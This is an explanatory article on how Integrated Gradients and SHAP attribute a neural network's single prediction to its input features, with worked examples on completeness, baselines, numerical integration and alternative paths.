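# Integrated Gradients and SHAP: how they attribute a neural network's prediction to its inputs, and what the scores explain

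## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each gives every input feature a score, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and a reference prediction. Suppose a model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 0.7 and the average applicant's at 0.2. The scores then divide the extra 0.5 among income, existing debt, age and the model's other inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Both methods borrow from economic work on how to divide a shared bill.

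The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. It distinguishes attribution from explanation in the wider sense, which can also take the form of examples or rules, and from the causal question of what would happen if someone changed a feature.

For this purpose, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. An object-recognition network might take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Such a network usually returns one score for each kind of object, so the user first picks which score to explain, such as the one for "reflex camera". A feature is any part of the input that gets its own attribution score, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table of loan applications.

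Dividing a prediction also takes a point of comparison. When people blame an outcome on a cause, Sundararajan and colleagues point out, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Their stand-in for that absence is a baseline x′, a single reference input on which the network's score is close to neutral. For a picture it could be an all-black image. The attribution is then a list of numbers a_1, ..., a_n that should satisfy

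a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n = f(x) − f(x′).

This property, called completeness, matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an estimated insurance premium. If a customer's premium is 300 dollars above the reference, the scores should add up to 300 dollars. But completeness alone does little to determine the individual scores, because any list of numbers with the right total satisfies it. For the picture, it provides one equation for 150,528 unknowns.

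### The linear case

For one kind of model there is an answer that hardly anyone disputes. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, along with a constant:

f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + ... + w_n x_n.

For a linear model, subtracting the output at the baseline from the prediction cancels the constant and leaves one term per feature, w_i(x_i − x′_i). *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), whose intended applications were advertising and investment portfolios rather than neural networks, treats these terms as the natural attributions. A common variant replaces the baseline with the average value of each feature in the data, so that feature i scores w_i(x_i − mean of x_i). These scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, because a linear model's average output equals its output at the average input.

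Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, work through the model 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Both features have a mean of zero, so each score is the coefficient times the feature's value. At the input (1/2, 1/3), x1 scores 2 × 1/2 = 1 and x2 scores −3 × 1/3 = −1. The scores sum to zero because the prediction, 4, equals the average prediction. A total of zero can therefore occur even when two features have sizeable effects in opposite directions.

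The answer is uncontroversial because the features do not interact. Raising x1 by one unit adds 2 to the output whatever the value of x2, so there is no joint effect to divide between them. Integrated Gradients gives these scores on a linear model, and Lundberg and Lee note that SHAP does too if the features are independent. The scores still depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the score of x1 changes from 1 to −1, since 1/2 is below the baseline value of 1.

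### Where gradients fall short

A neural network is nonlinear because it alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. A popular choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Stacking many of these layers makes the effect of one feature depend on the values of the others.

The gradient is the obvious substitute for the weights. It is a list of slopes, one for each feature, and each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature rises slightly and the rest stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the weights. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives a score for that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call this method, gradient times input, a reasonable starting point. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order (straight-line) estimate of how the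 output would change if the input dropped to zero.

A straight-line estimate can be far off when the changes are large. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm that buys a good abroad, where spending is the amount times the unit price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each slope at the final values by the change in that input gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, but spending rose by only 86, so a firm that used them to set its departments' bonuses would hold the departments responsible for 44.5 of extra spending that didn't happen.

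Gradient times input can also give a score that is too low. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a simple function that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), evaluated at x = 2 with a baseline of x = 0. The function equals x up to x = 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU returns zero. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, and by completeness the only feature must have a score of 1. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and gradient times input gives 0 × 2 = 0.

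Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it also occurs in real image classifiers. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took 30 random photographs and ran a classifier on versions of each, from completely black to full brightness. The score of the winning class levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them it did so by about 20% brightness. Gradients at the original photograph are therefore taken where the score has almost stopped changing with brightness. In one photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. If the prediction had depended on those regions, one would expect the score to drop, although this is a single picture and a partly blacked-out photograph is an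 unusual input for a classifier.

Switching features off one at a time instead of using gradients does not help much. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider a model that outputs 1 if either x1 or x2 is 1. At (1, 1), changing x1 alone leaves the output at 1, and so does changing x2 alone. Both features therefore score zero, although the output would be 0 if both were 0. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) build a small ReLU network on which the method fails in the same way. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that a method has to vary every subset of the features, which is the approach SHAP takes.

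### A running example

Even a function small enough to work through by hand can have no obvious attribution. Take f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Its output is ReLU(2) = 2 at the input and ReLU(−1) = 0 at the baseline, so the scores should add up to the difference, 2. Both slopes at (2, 1) equal 1, so gradient times input gives scores of (2, 1), which add up to 3.

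The surplus comes from the bias, the constant −1 inside the ReLU. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of a ReLU network equals gradient times input plus a matching term for the biases. Here, 2 = (2 + 1) − 1. Without the bias, the output at (2, 1) would be 3, the same as the total from gradient times input. Subtracting the baseline's output cancels the bias in a linear model, but not in the running example, because the ReLU is off at the baseline and on at the input.

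The bias also makes the scores jump. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10. Just below x = 10, gradient times input gives x a score of zero. Just above x = 10, the output is barely more than zero, but x scores slightly over 10, with the remaining −10 assigned to the bias. The scores in the running example also jump where x1 + x2 passes 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the bias term and report it next to the feature scores. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, their method gives all the credit to the constant 1 at the front. This avoids choosing a baseline, but it credits a part of the network when the question was about the inputs. (For image networks, they fold the bias terms back into a map over the picture, as an approximation.) They support their approach with a theorem that no method giving one score per feature can, in general, satisfy a loose form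 of completeness and also return the same scores throughout a region where the function is linear. A linear piece in n features has n weights and a constant, which is one more number than n scores can report. If such a method satisfies completeness, it therefore can't also report the local slopes.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP make that trade. They assign all the credit to the features, so in the running example the surplus of 1 must be subtracted from the scores of x1 and x2, which are (2, 1). Subtracting it in proportion to those scores gives (4/3, 2/3), the Integrated Gradients result. Subtracting 1/2 from each gives (3/2, 1/2), the SHAP result with a baseline of (0, 0). Both pairs add up to 2, so completeness doesn't favor either.

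### From shared costs to neural networks

Economists know this kind of dispute from cost sharing. Suppose two departments share a storage plan on which the first terabyte is free and each further terabyte costs a dollar. If one department uses two terabytes and the other uses one, the bill is ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2 dollars, and the departments have to settle who gets the benefit of the free terabyte.

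Lloyd Shapley published a general rule for dividing a joint gain or cost in 1953. Each player's share is the average difference the player makes by joining the group, over all possible joining orders. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the idea to quantities that vary continuously, where the rule adds up marginal costs as all the demands grow together. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) apply this framework to machine learning by treating the model as the cost function, the features as players and the attributions as cost shares. Completeness corresponds to what economists call budget balance, the requirement that the shares add up to the total cost.

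Sun and Sundararajan observe that the analogy between attribution and cost sharing is close but not perfect. Cost sharing starts from zero demand, while attribution can start from any baseline. Cost-sharing theory also assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, so negative shares make no sense there. In attribution, a negative score is meaningful because a feature can lower a prediction.

The first uses of these ideas on individual predictions predate SHAP by some years. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, explained single classifications with cooperative game theory and used sampling to keep the computation manageable. Other groups built attribution methods without starting from economics:

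- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the behaviour of the complex model near the input in question.
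- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences backward to the features.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier Shapley-based methods all produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus a number for each feature that is present. They argued that Shapley values are the best choice for those numbers. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that LIME might sample only the flat region around the input, and that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so it still counts changes in the output that occur before the flat region.

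### One prediction or a whole dataset

Both methods explain one prediction at a time, and the features that matter for one prediction can be quite different from those the model relies on overall. In the linear model 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, x2 has the larger weight, and because both features have the same spread, it matters more across the dataset. At the input (1, 0), however, x2 equals its mean and scores zero, while x1 scores 2. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that globally important features may not matter locally, and vice versa. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Another patient with the same diagnosis could have a different list.

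Shapley values are used both to explain single predictions and to measure the importance of features across a whole dataset, and the two uses are easily confused. Sundararajan and Najmi consider only the first, asking, for example, why a model made its decision about a particular loan applicant. They set aside the literature that divides a regression's goodness of fit among its features, because it concerns all of the training data. SAGE, a more recent measure, uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among the features, and Sarpong and Commey treat it as a boundary case because it also covers a whole dataset. The terminology can add to the confusion. Srinivas and Fleuret use "local" for the effect of small changes in a feature and "global" for a division of the whole output, but both terms apply to a single prediction.

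Explanations of single predictions can be combined into an overview of the model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average a feature's scores over all inputs with the same value of that feature, then plot the average against the value. For a linear model, the plot is a straight line and loses no information. When features interact, the same value can score high for one input and low for another, and the average hides the difference.

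## How does Integrated Gradients turn gradients into scores?

To avoid the problem of saturation, Integrated Gradients computes its scores in four steps:

1. Draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x.
2. Take the gradient at each point on the line.
3. Average these gradients, which gives one average slope per feature.
4. Multiply each average slope by the amount its feature changes between the baseline and the input.

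For a photograph with a black baseline, the line is a series of copies that brighten steadily from black to the original. Sundararajan and colleagues write the score of feature i as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α is the fraction of the line already covered, so x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline when α = 0 and the input when α = 1. The term ∂f/∂x_i is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at that point. The integral is the area under a graph of this slope against α, and because α runs from 0 to 1, the area equals the average slope. The factor in front, x_i − x′_i, is the feature's change from baseline to input.

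In the running example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The number inside the ReLU is 3α − 1, which is negative until α = 1/3 and positive afterwards. Both slopes are therefore 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest, so both average 2/3. Since x1 changes by 2 and x2 by 1, the scores are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

Averaging also removes the jump in gradient-times-input scores where the ReLU switches on. With the same baseline and any input where x1 + x2 is above 1, the ReLU is on for a fraction 1 − 1/(x1 + x2) of the line, and each feature's score is its value times that fraction. The fraction is close to zero just past the switching point, so the scores grow gradually from zero.

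For the firm that buys a good abroad, Integrated Gradients assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. These scores add up to the actual rise of 86.

When a network saturates, some parts of the line contribute much more to the total than others. In a tutorial from TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, a classifier's probability of "fireboat" largely levels off after α = 0.6, so most of the total comes from the darker copies of the photograph.

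### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from school calculus. Let g(α) be the model's output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line:

g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)).

At the two ends, g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). Since g depends on a single number, the fundamental theorem of calculus applies, and adding up its slope from 0 to 1 gives its total change:

∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

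The remaining step is to split g′ among the features. When α rises by a tiny amount, feature i moves by (x_i − x′_i) times that amount, and the output responds by the slope ∂f/∂x_i times the feature's movement. Adding the responses to all the features gives the chain rule:

g′(α) = (x_1 − x′_1) ∂f/∂x_1 + ... + (x_n − x′_n) ∂f/∂x_n,

with every slope taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes f(x) − f(x′). On the right, each factor x_i − x′_i is a constant that can move outside its integral, which leaves exactly IG_1 + ... + IG_n.

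*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the same proof in one step by citing the fundamental theorem for line integrals. That theorem also holds for curved paths, so completeness is no reason to prefer the straight line.

### Kinks and ties

The proof uses the slope of g, but a ReLU has no slope at the exact point where it switches on, which is α = 1/3 in the running example. This doesn't affect the result, because a single point has no width and adds nothing to an area. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require only that the function be continuous and "differentiable almost everywhere", meaning that the points where its derivatives are missing or jump have a total size of zero. They note that networks built from ReLUs, pooling and similar operations meet this condition.

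The partial derivatives must exist almost everywhere on the path itself, because a set can have zero size in the space of inputs and still contain the whole path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x1, x2), the larger of two numbers, explained at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The function's kinks lie on the diagonal x1 = x2, which has zero area. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along that diagonal, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and the scores are undefined. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* uses counterexamples to reject the argument, common in deep learning, that kinks can be ignored because they have zero size.

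Software returns scores on the diagonal anyway, and they depend on how the programmer wrote the function. Where a convex function such as the ReLU has a kink, PyTorch, another library for neural networks, uses the smallest of the possible slopes, which for the ReLU is 0. If the programmer writes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, PyTorch gives x1 a slope of 0 and x2 a slope of 1 on the diagonal, so the scores are (0, 1). Writing it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 reverses the scores. PyTorch's built-in command *torch.amax* splits the gradient equally between tied values, which gives (1/2, 1/2). These differences violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores.

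The total is 1 in all three cases, which follows from a general result. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, proved that for a broad class of functions, including ReLU networks, the gradients that software returns at kinks still add up to the right total along any path. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, extended the result to every continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces. So completeness holds in practice even where the division between the features is arbitrary.

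Smoothing the kinks would resolve the tie. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that can approximate it arbitrarily closely. They proved that the scores approach those of the original network as the approximation improves, provided that almost none of the path's length lies on kinks. The diagonal path doesn't meet this condition, but every softplus version of the maximum gives (1/2, 1/2) there.

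Exact ties may not be very rare in images, since two pixels of the same colour stay equal along the whole line from a black baseline. Near-ties are a problem too. At (1, 0.99), the maximum depends only on x1 along the whole line, so the scores are (1, 0), but at (0.99, 1) they are (0, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that for models with ReLU or max functions there may be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input. If the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, so do the scores.

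### Computing the scores

A computer can't take the gradient at infinitely many points, so it takes it at m evenly spaced ones and averages:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × [sum over k = 1, ..., m of ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))].

One gradient calculation returns the slopes for all the features, so fifty steps take fifty gradient calculations, whether the input has two features or 150,528.

This formula uses the right-hand end of each interval. In the running example, it gives the following scores:

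| Steps (m) | Points with slope 1 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 67 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 2.01 |
| Exact integral | – | 1.333... | 0.666... | 2 |

The totals are too high because the ReLU switches on partway through one interval, and the formula treats it as on for the whole interval. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each interval, gives totals of 1.875, 1.95 and 1.995 for the same numbers of steps.

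Gauss–Legendre quadrature instead spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights. With m points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. The slopes in the foreign-purchase example are quadratic in α, so two points give those scores exactly. This guarantee doesn't apply to a ReLU network whose slopes jump along the line, because polynomials are continuous. The *Integrated Gradients* guide for Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, includes a small ReLU function whose output along the line is the same as in the running example. With 100 steps of Gauss–Legendre, the total is off by 0.0057, only a little better than the 0.01 from right-hand points.

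Choosing the points to suit the model can reduce the error without adding steps. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error that grows with how fast the gradient changes and with the square of the gap between points, then spaces the points to minimise that bound. Changing the model can also reduce the error. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built a network for graph-structured data entirely from polynomial operations. For a network of four blocks, Gauss–Legendre with eight points is then exact up to rounding. However, this doesn't help explain an existing ReLU network.

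### How many steps are enough?

Completeness means that the scores should sum to f(x) − f(x′). In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of that difference. They advised developers to check the sum and add steps if it was too far off.

Current software documentation gives similar advice. The reference page for Captum's *Integrated Gradients* lists 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre as the defaults, and the function can return the gap in the total, which Captum calls the convergence delta. Google Cloud recommends starting at 50 steps and adding more until the total is close enough, but its service accepts at most 100. TensorFlow's tutorial repeats the range of 20 to 300 and adds that an accurate result can take thousands of steps.

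That warning is relevant to language models, for which two papers used far more than 100 steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. About 500 were enough for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but the Qwen model converged more slowly, so the experiments used 1,000 for it. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

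The scores can add up to the correct total and still be wrong, because errors in different features can cancel out. For f(x1, x2) = x1² − x2² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the exact scores are 1 and −1. Four right-hand points give 1.25 and −1.25, so both scores are off by 25%, but they add up to the correct total of zero. Increasing m and checking whether the individual scores change is a safer test.

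*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes both checks for a related method, which divides a change in an image model's output among routes through the network. The contributions summed to within 1% of the output change, even at the smallest number of steps. At 64 steps, the typical individual contribution was at least a hundred times larger than its error, measured against the values at 512 steps.

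### What the 2017 paper showed

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to chosen examples in five kinds of model. They didn't rely on controlled tests because they could not find one that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. If they altered the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the prediction fell, it might fall simply because the altered picture looked unlike anything in the training data. Measuring how much of the attribution landed inside a box drawn around the object would penalise a method that correctly attributed the prediction to the background.

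The first demonstration used GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, with a black image as the baseline. The researchers displayed the scores from Integrated Gradients and from gradient times input next to each photograph, and judged by eye that Integrated Gradients better reflected the image's distinctive features. The features a person finds distinctive may not be the ones the network used.

The second model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the example shown, the scores clustered on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. The researchers concluded that the network focused on the boundaries of lesions. They marked the visible lesions on the photograph for comparison, but one image can't show how often the scores and the lesions coincide.

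"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. Many of the high-scoring words matched rules that people already used, such as "how many" for a number. The scores also suggested a new rule, that "total number" signals a numeric answer, and exposed a bad one, in which the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. The paper also applies the method to a translation system, dividing the probability of each German output word among the English input words. The probability of "Morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning" and that of "und" mostly to "and", as one would hope. This model needed 100 to 1,000 steps to approximate the integral because it was highly nonlinear.

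The chemistry models predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%. In another version of the network, W1N2, several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the design and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs, so any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of each type of bond, contributed identically to the prediction.

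This is the most convincing of the five demonstrations, because the researchers inferred a fault from the scores and could confirm it by inspecting the network's design. It is weaker evidence that integrating the gradients was necessary. Atoms that contribute identically should also have identical gradients at the input, so gradient times input would probably have revealed the same fault.

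## What should the input be compared with, and along which path?

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline, which the formula doesn't specify. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gave scores of (4/3, 2/3). If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the line to the input consists of the points (1 + α, α), so the number inside the ReLU is 2α and both slopes are 1 along the whole line. Each feature changes by 1, so the scores are (1, 1). The output is 0 at both baselines, so the scores sum to 2 either way.

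Neither result is a mistake, because each compares the bill with that of a different month. In the storage-plan version of the example, the baseline (0, 0) is a month when nobody stored anything, and (1, 0) is a month when the first department had already used up the free terabyte. From (1, 0), each department added one terabyte at full price, so each owes a dollar. If the second department had used the free terabyte instead, the baseline would be (0, 1) and the scores would be (2, 0).

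### A neutral baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with an output close to zero, so that users can read the scores as dividing up the prediction itself. All three baselines above meet this condition, so it doesn't determine which one to use. It also allows odd baselines, such as a photograph of a microscope altered imperceptibly until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. With that baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture could include artefacts of the microscope.

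The researchers therefore added a second condition, that the baseline should contain no signal. In object recognition, a black image and an image of random noise both meet this condition, and the black image may show edges more cleanly.

With a black baseline, however, any pixel that is already black scores zero whatever its role in the prediction, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found that the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the prediction "killer whale". They also imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a patient whose blood sugar is 0 gets a score of zero for that feature, although that level would be fatal.

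This is partly by design, since a missing feature shouldn't get credit. The trouble is that black can mean either that nothing is there or that a black object is. The main alternatives for images avoid this ambiguity to varying degrees:

| Baseline | What replaces each pixel | Pixels that score near zero because they match the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | The same colour everywhere | Pixels of that colour |
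| Maximum distance | The valid value farthest from the pixel's own | None |
| Blurred | A weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours | Pixels similar to their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | A random value | Pixels that happen to match the noise |
| Training data | The same pixel in a random training image | Pixels that happen to match that image |

The maximum-distance baseline solves the matching problem, but it represents missing information poorly because it still contains a lot of information about the original image. Averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline also solves the matching problem, since no pixel can match both, but it is hard to justify choosing those two colours over others.

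In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines but did not name a best one. They used 1,000 photographs that the image classifier Inception V4 had labelled correctly, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with average or blurred values, and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such tests favour baselines that resemble the removal method. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map's scores, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random map.

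### Averaging over many baselines

If no single input represents missing information well, one option is to use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average Integrated Gradients over baselines from a background distribution D, usually the training data. They call the result expected gradients:

EG_i(x) = average of IG_i(x; x′) over baselines x′ from D,

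where IG_i(x; x′) is the Integrated Gradients score with baseline x′. That score is already an average over the line, so the two averages can be combined into one:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))].

Here E is the average over random baselines x′ from D and random values of α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, we pick a random baseline and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, compute the gradient with respect to x_i at that point, and multiply it by x_i − x′_i. We repeat this many times and average the results, so we don't need to integrate along the whole line for each baseline. The gradient explainer in the SHAP library uses this method.

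Suppose the background distribution for the running example consists of (0, 0) and (2, 0) in equal shares. From (2, 0), x1 doesn't change, so the scores are (0, 1). Averaging these with the scores from (0, 0), which are (4/3, 2/3), gives (2/3, 5/6), so x1 gets some credit even though it matches one of the baselines. The scores add up to 3/2, which is the prediction, 2, minus the average output at the two baselines, 1/2.

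For expected gradients, completeness means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over D. For a linear model, the score of feature i is w_i(x_i − mean of x_i). Expected gradients keeps implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy property from Integrated Gradients. It also keeps symmetry, but Lundstrom and colleagues add the condition that the background distribution must treat the two symmetric features interchangeably.

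Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 benchmark scores, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, typically by about 2%. Their significance test gives a p-value of 0.00007, but it treats the 18 scores as independent trials even though they are closely related. Expected gradients needs more samples to converge because it averages over baselines as well as points on the line.

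Averaging over baselines still requires choosing the distribution they are drawn from. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* uses an all-zero sequence as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and ten random shuffles of the DNA sequence under study for expected gradients. Each shuffle keeps the same letters, so it differs from the original only in their order. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, object that randomly drawn images have little to do with the image being explained, and that the irrelevant differences add noise.

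Looking at the maps is a risky way to settle such disputes. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector produced a more natural-looking map of the digit. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. For the digit 0, the corner was black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would have given the corner a score of zero.

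### Why the maps look noisy

Maps from Integrated Gradients often look speckled, with high scores on scattered background pixels. One reason is that a deep network's gradient can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. Myana, Jha and Wu point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) that standard training puts no direct limit on these fluctuations. Averaging the gradient along a line cancels only some of them.

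Saturation is another source of noise. Where the output is flat along the line, the terms (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i add up to almost zero across pixels, but individual terms can still be large because positive and negative ones cancel. Each term adds to the score of its own pixel. Checking completeness can't reveal this noise, because the total is correct.

SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Sturmfels and colleagues show that it is very similar to expected gradients with baselines scattered around the input. They suggest that the maps look smoother because the added noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels. If so, the smoothness partly reflects how the network behaves on noisy images, which may differ from its behaviour on the original.

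Scores can also jump near a tie, as they did for max(x1, x2). Lundstrom and colleagues give a more extreme example, |x1 − x2|, the distance between two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1, 0.99), x1 is larger along the whole line from the baseline, so the scores are (1, −0.99). At (1, 1.01), x1 is smaller along the whole line, so the scores are (−1, 1.01). The output is 0.01 at both points, but the small change in x2 reverses the sign of both scores, and the reversal doesn't shrink as the two points get closer together.

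This jump occurs partly because the baseline (0, 0) lies on the function's kink. With a baseline of (1/2, 0) instead, x1 scores 0.5 at the first input and 0.48 at the second. Averaging over baselines could therefore reduce such jumps, as long as few of the baselines lie on a kink.

For models whose gradient changes at a limited rate, Lundstrom and colleagues bound how much a feature's score can change when the input moves. Moving the input by a distance d changes the score of feature i by at most (M + rL/2) × d, where M is the steepest slope for that feature, r is the feature's range, and L is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. The first term accounts for the change in x_i − x′_i. The second accounts for the shift of the line from the baseline to the input, which is zero at the baseline and d at the input, so it averages d/2.

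### Other paths

A path method can also take a different route from the baseline to the input. If γ(α) is the point reached at stage α, feature i scores

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(α)) × γ_i′(α) dα,

where γ_i′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes at that stage. In the running example, suppose the path from (0, 0) first raises x1 to 2 and then raises x2 to 1. The output goes from 0 to 1 to 2, so the scores are (1, 1). If x2 rises first, the output stays at 0 until x1 starts to rise, and the scores are (2, 0).

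Every such path satisfies completeness and gives an unused feature a score of zero. Linearity holds if the path is the same for every model, but it can fail if the path depends on the model, because two models and their sum may then have three different paths. Symmetry can fail if the path treats equivalent features differently.

Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. It changes both the baseline and the path to avoid introducing information from outside the image. The blurring doesn't depend on the network, so linearity and implementation invariance hold. Symmetry isn't guaranteed, because two pixels can start and end at the same values but change differently in between, depending on their neighbours.

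*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) keeps the black baseline but chooses the path step by step, moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first. In the paper's example, a photograph of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. The method preserves implementation invariance, since the gradients depend only on the function, but it does not preserve linearity. Myana and colleagues object that avoiding large gradients discards useful signal along with the noise.

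IG² changes both the baseline and the path, and it builds both from the network itself. To explain a picture of a Doberman, it works as follows:

1. Pick a reference image from another class.
2. Change the Doberman picture in small steps, each of which brings the activations in one of the network's last layers closer to those for the reference image.
3. Use the final altered picture as the baseline.
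4. Add up the gradients along the steps between that baseline and the original picture.

The scores then reflect the differences the network uses to distinguish a Doberman from the other class. Because the steps change the output quickly, little of the path lies in flat regions. Zhuo and Ge report better attributions than those from earlier methods on photographs, handwritten digits, faces, questions and maps of defects in silicon wafers.

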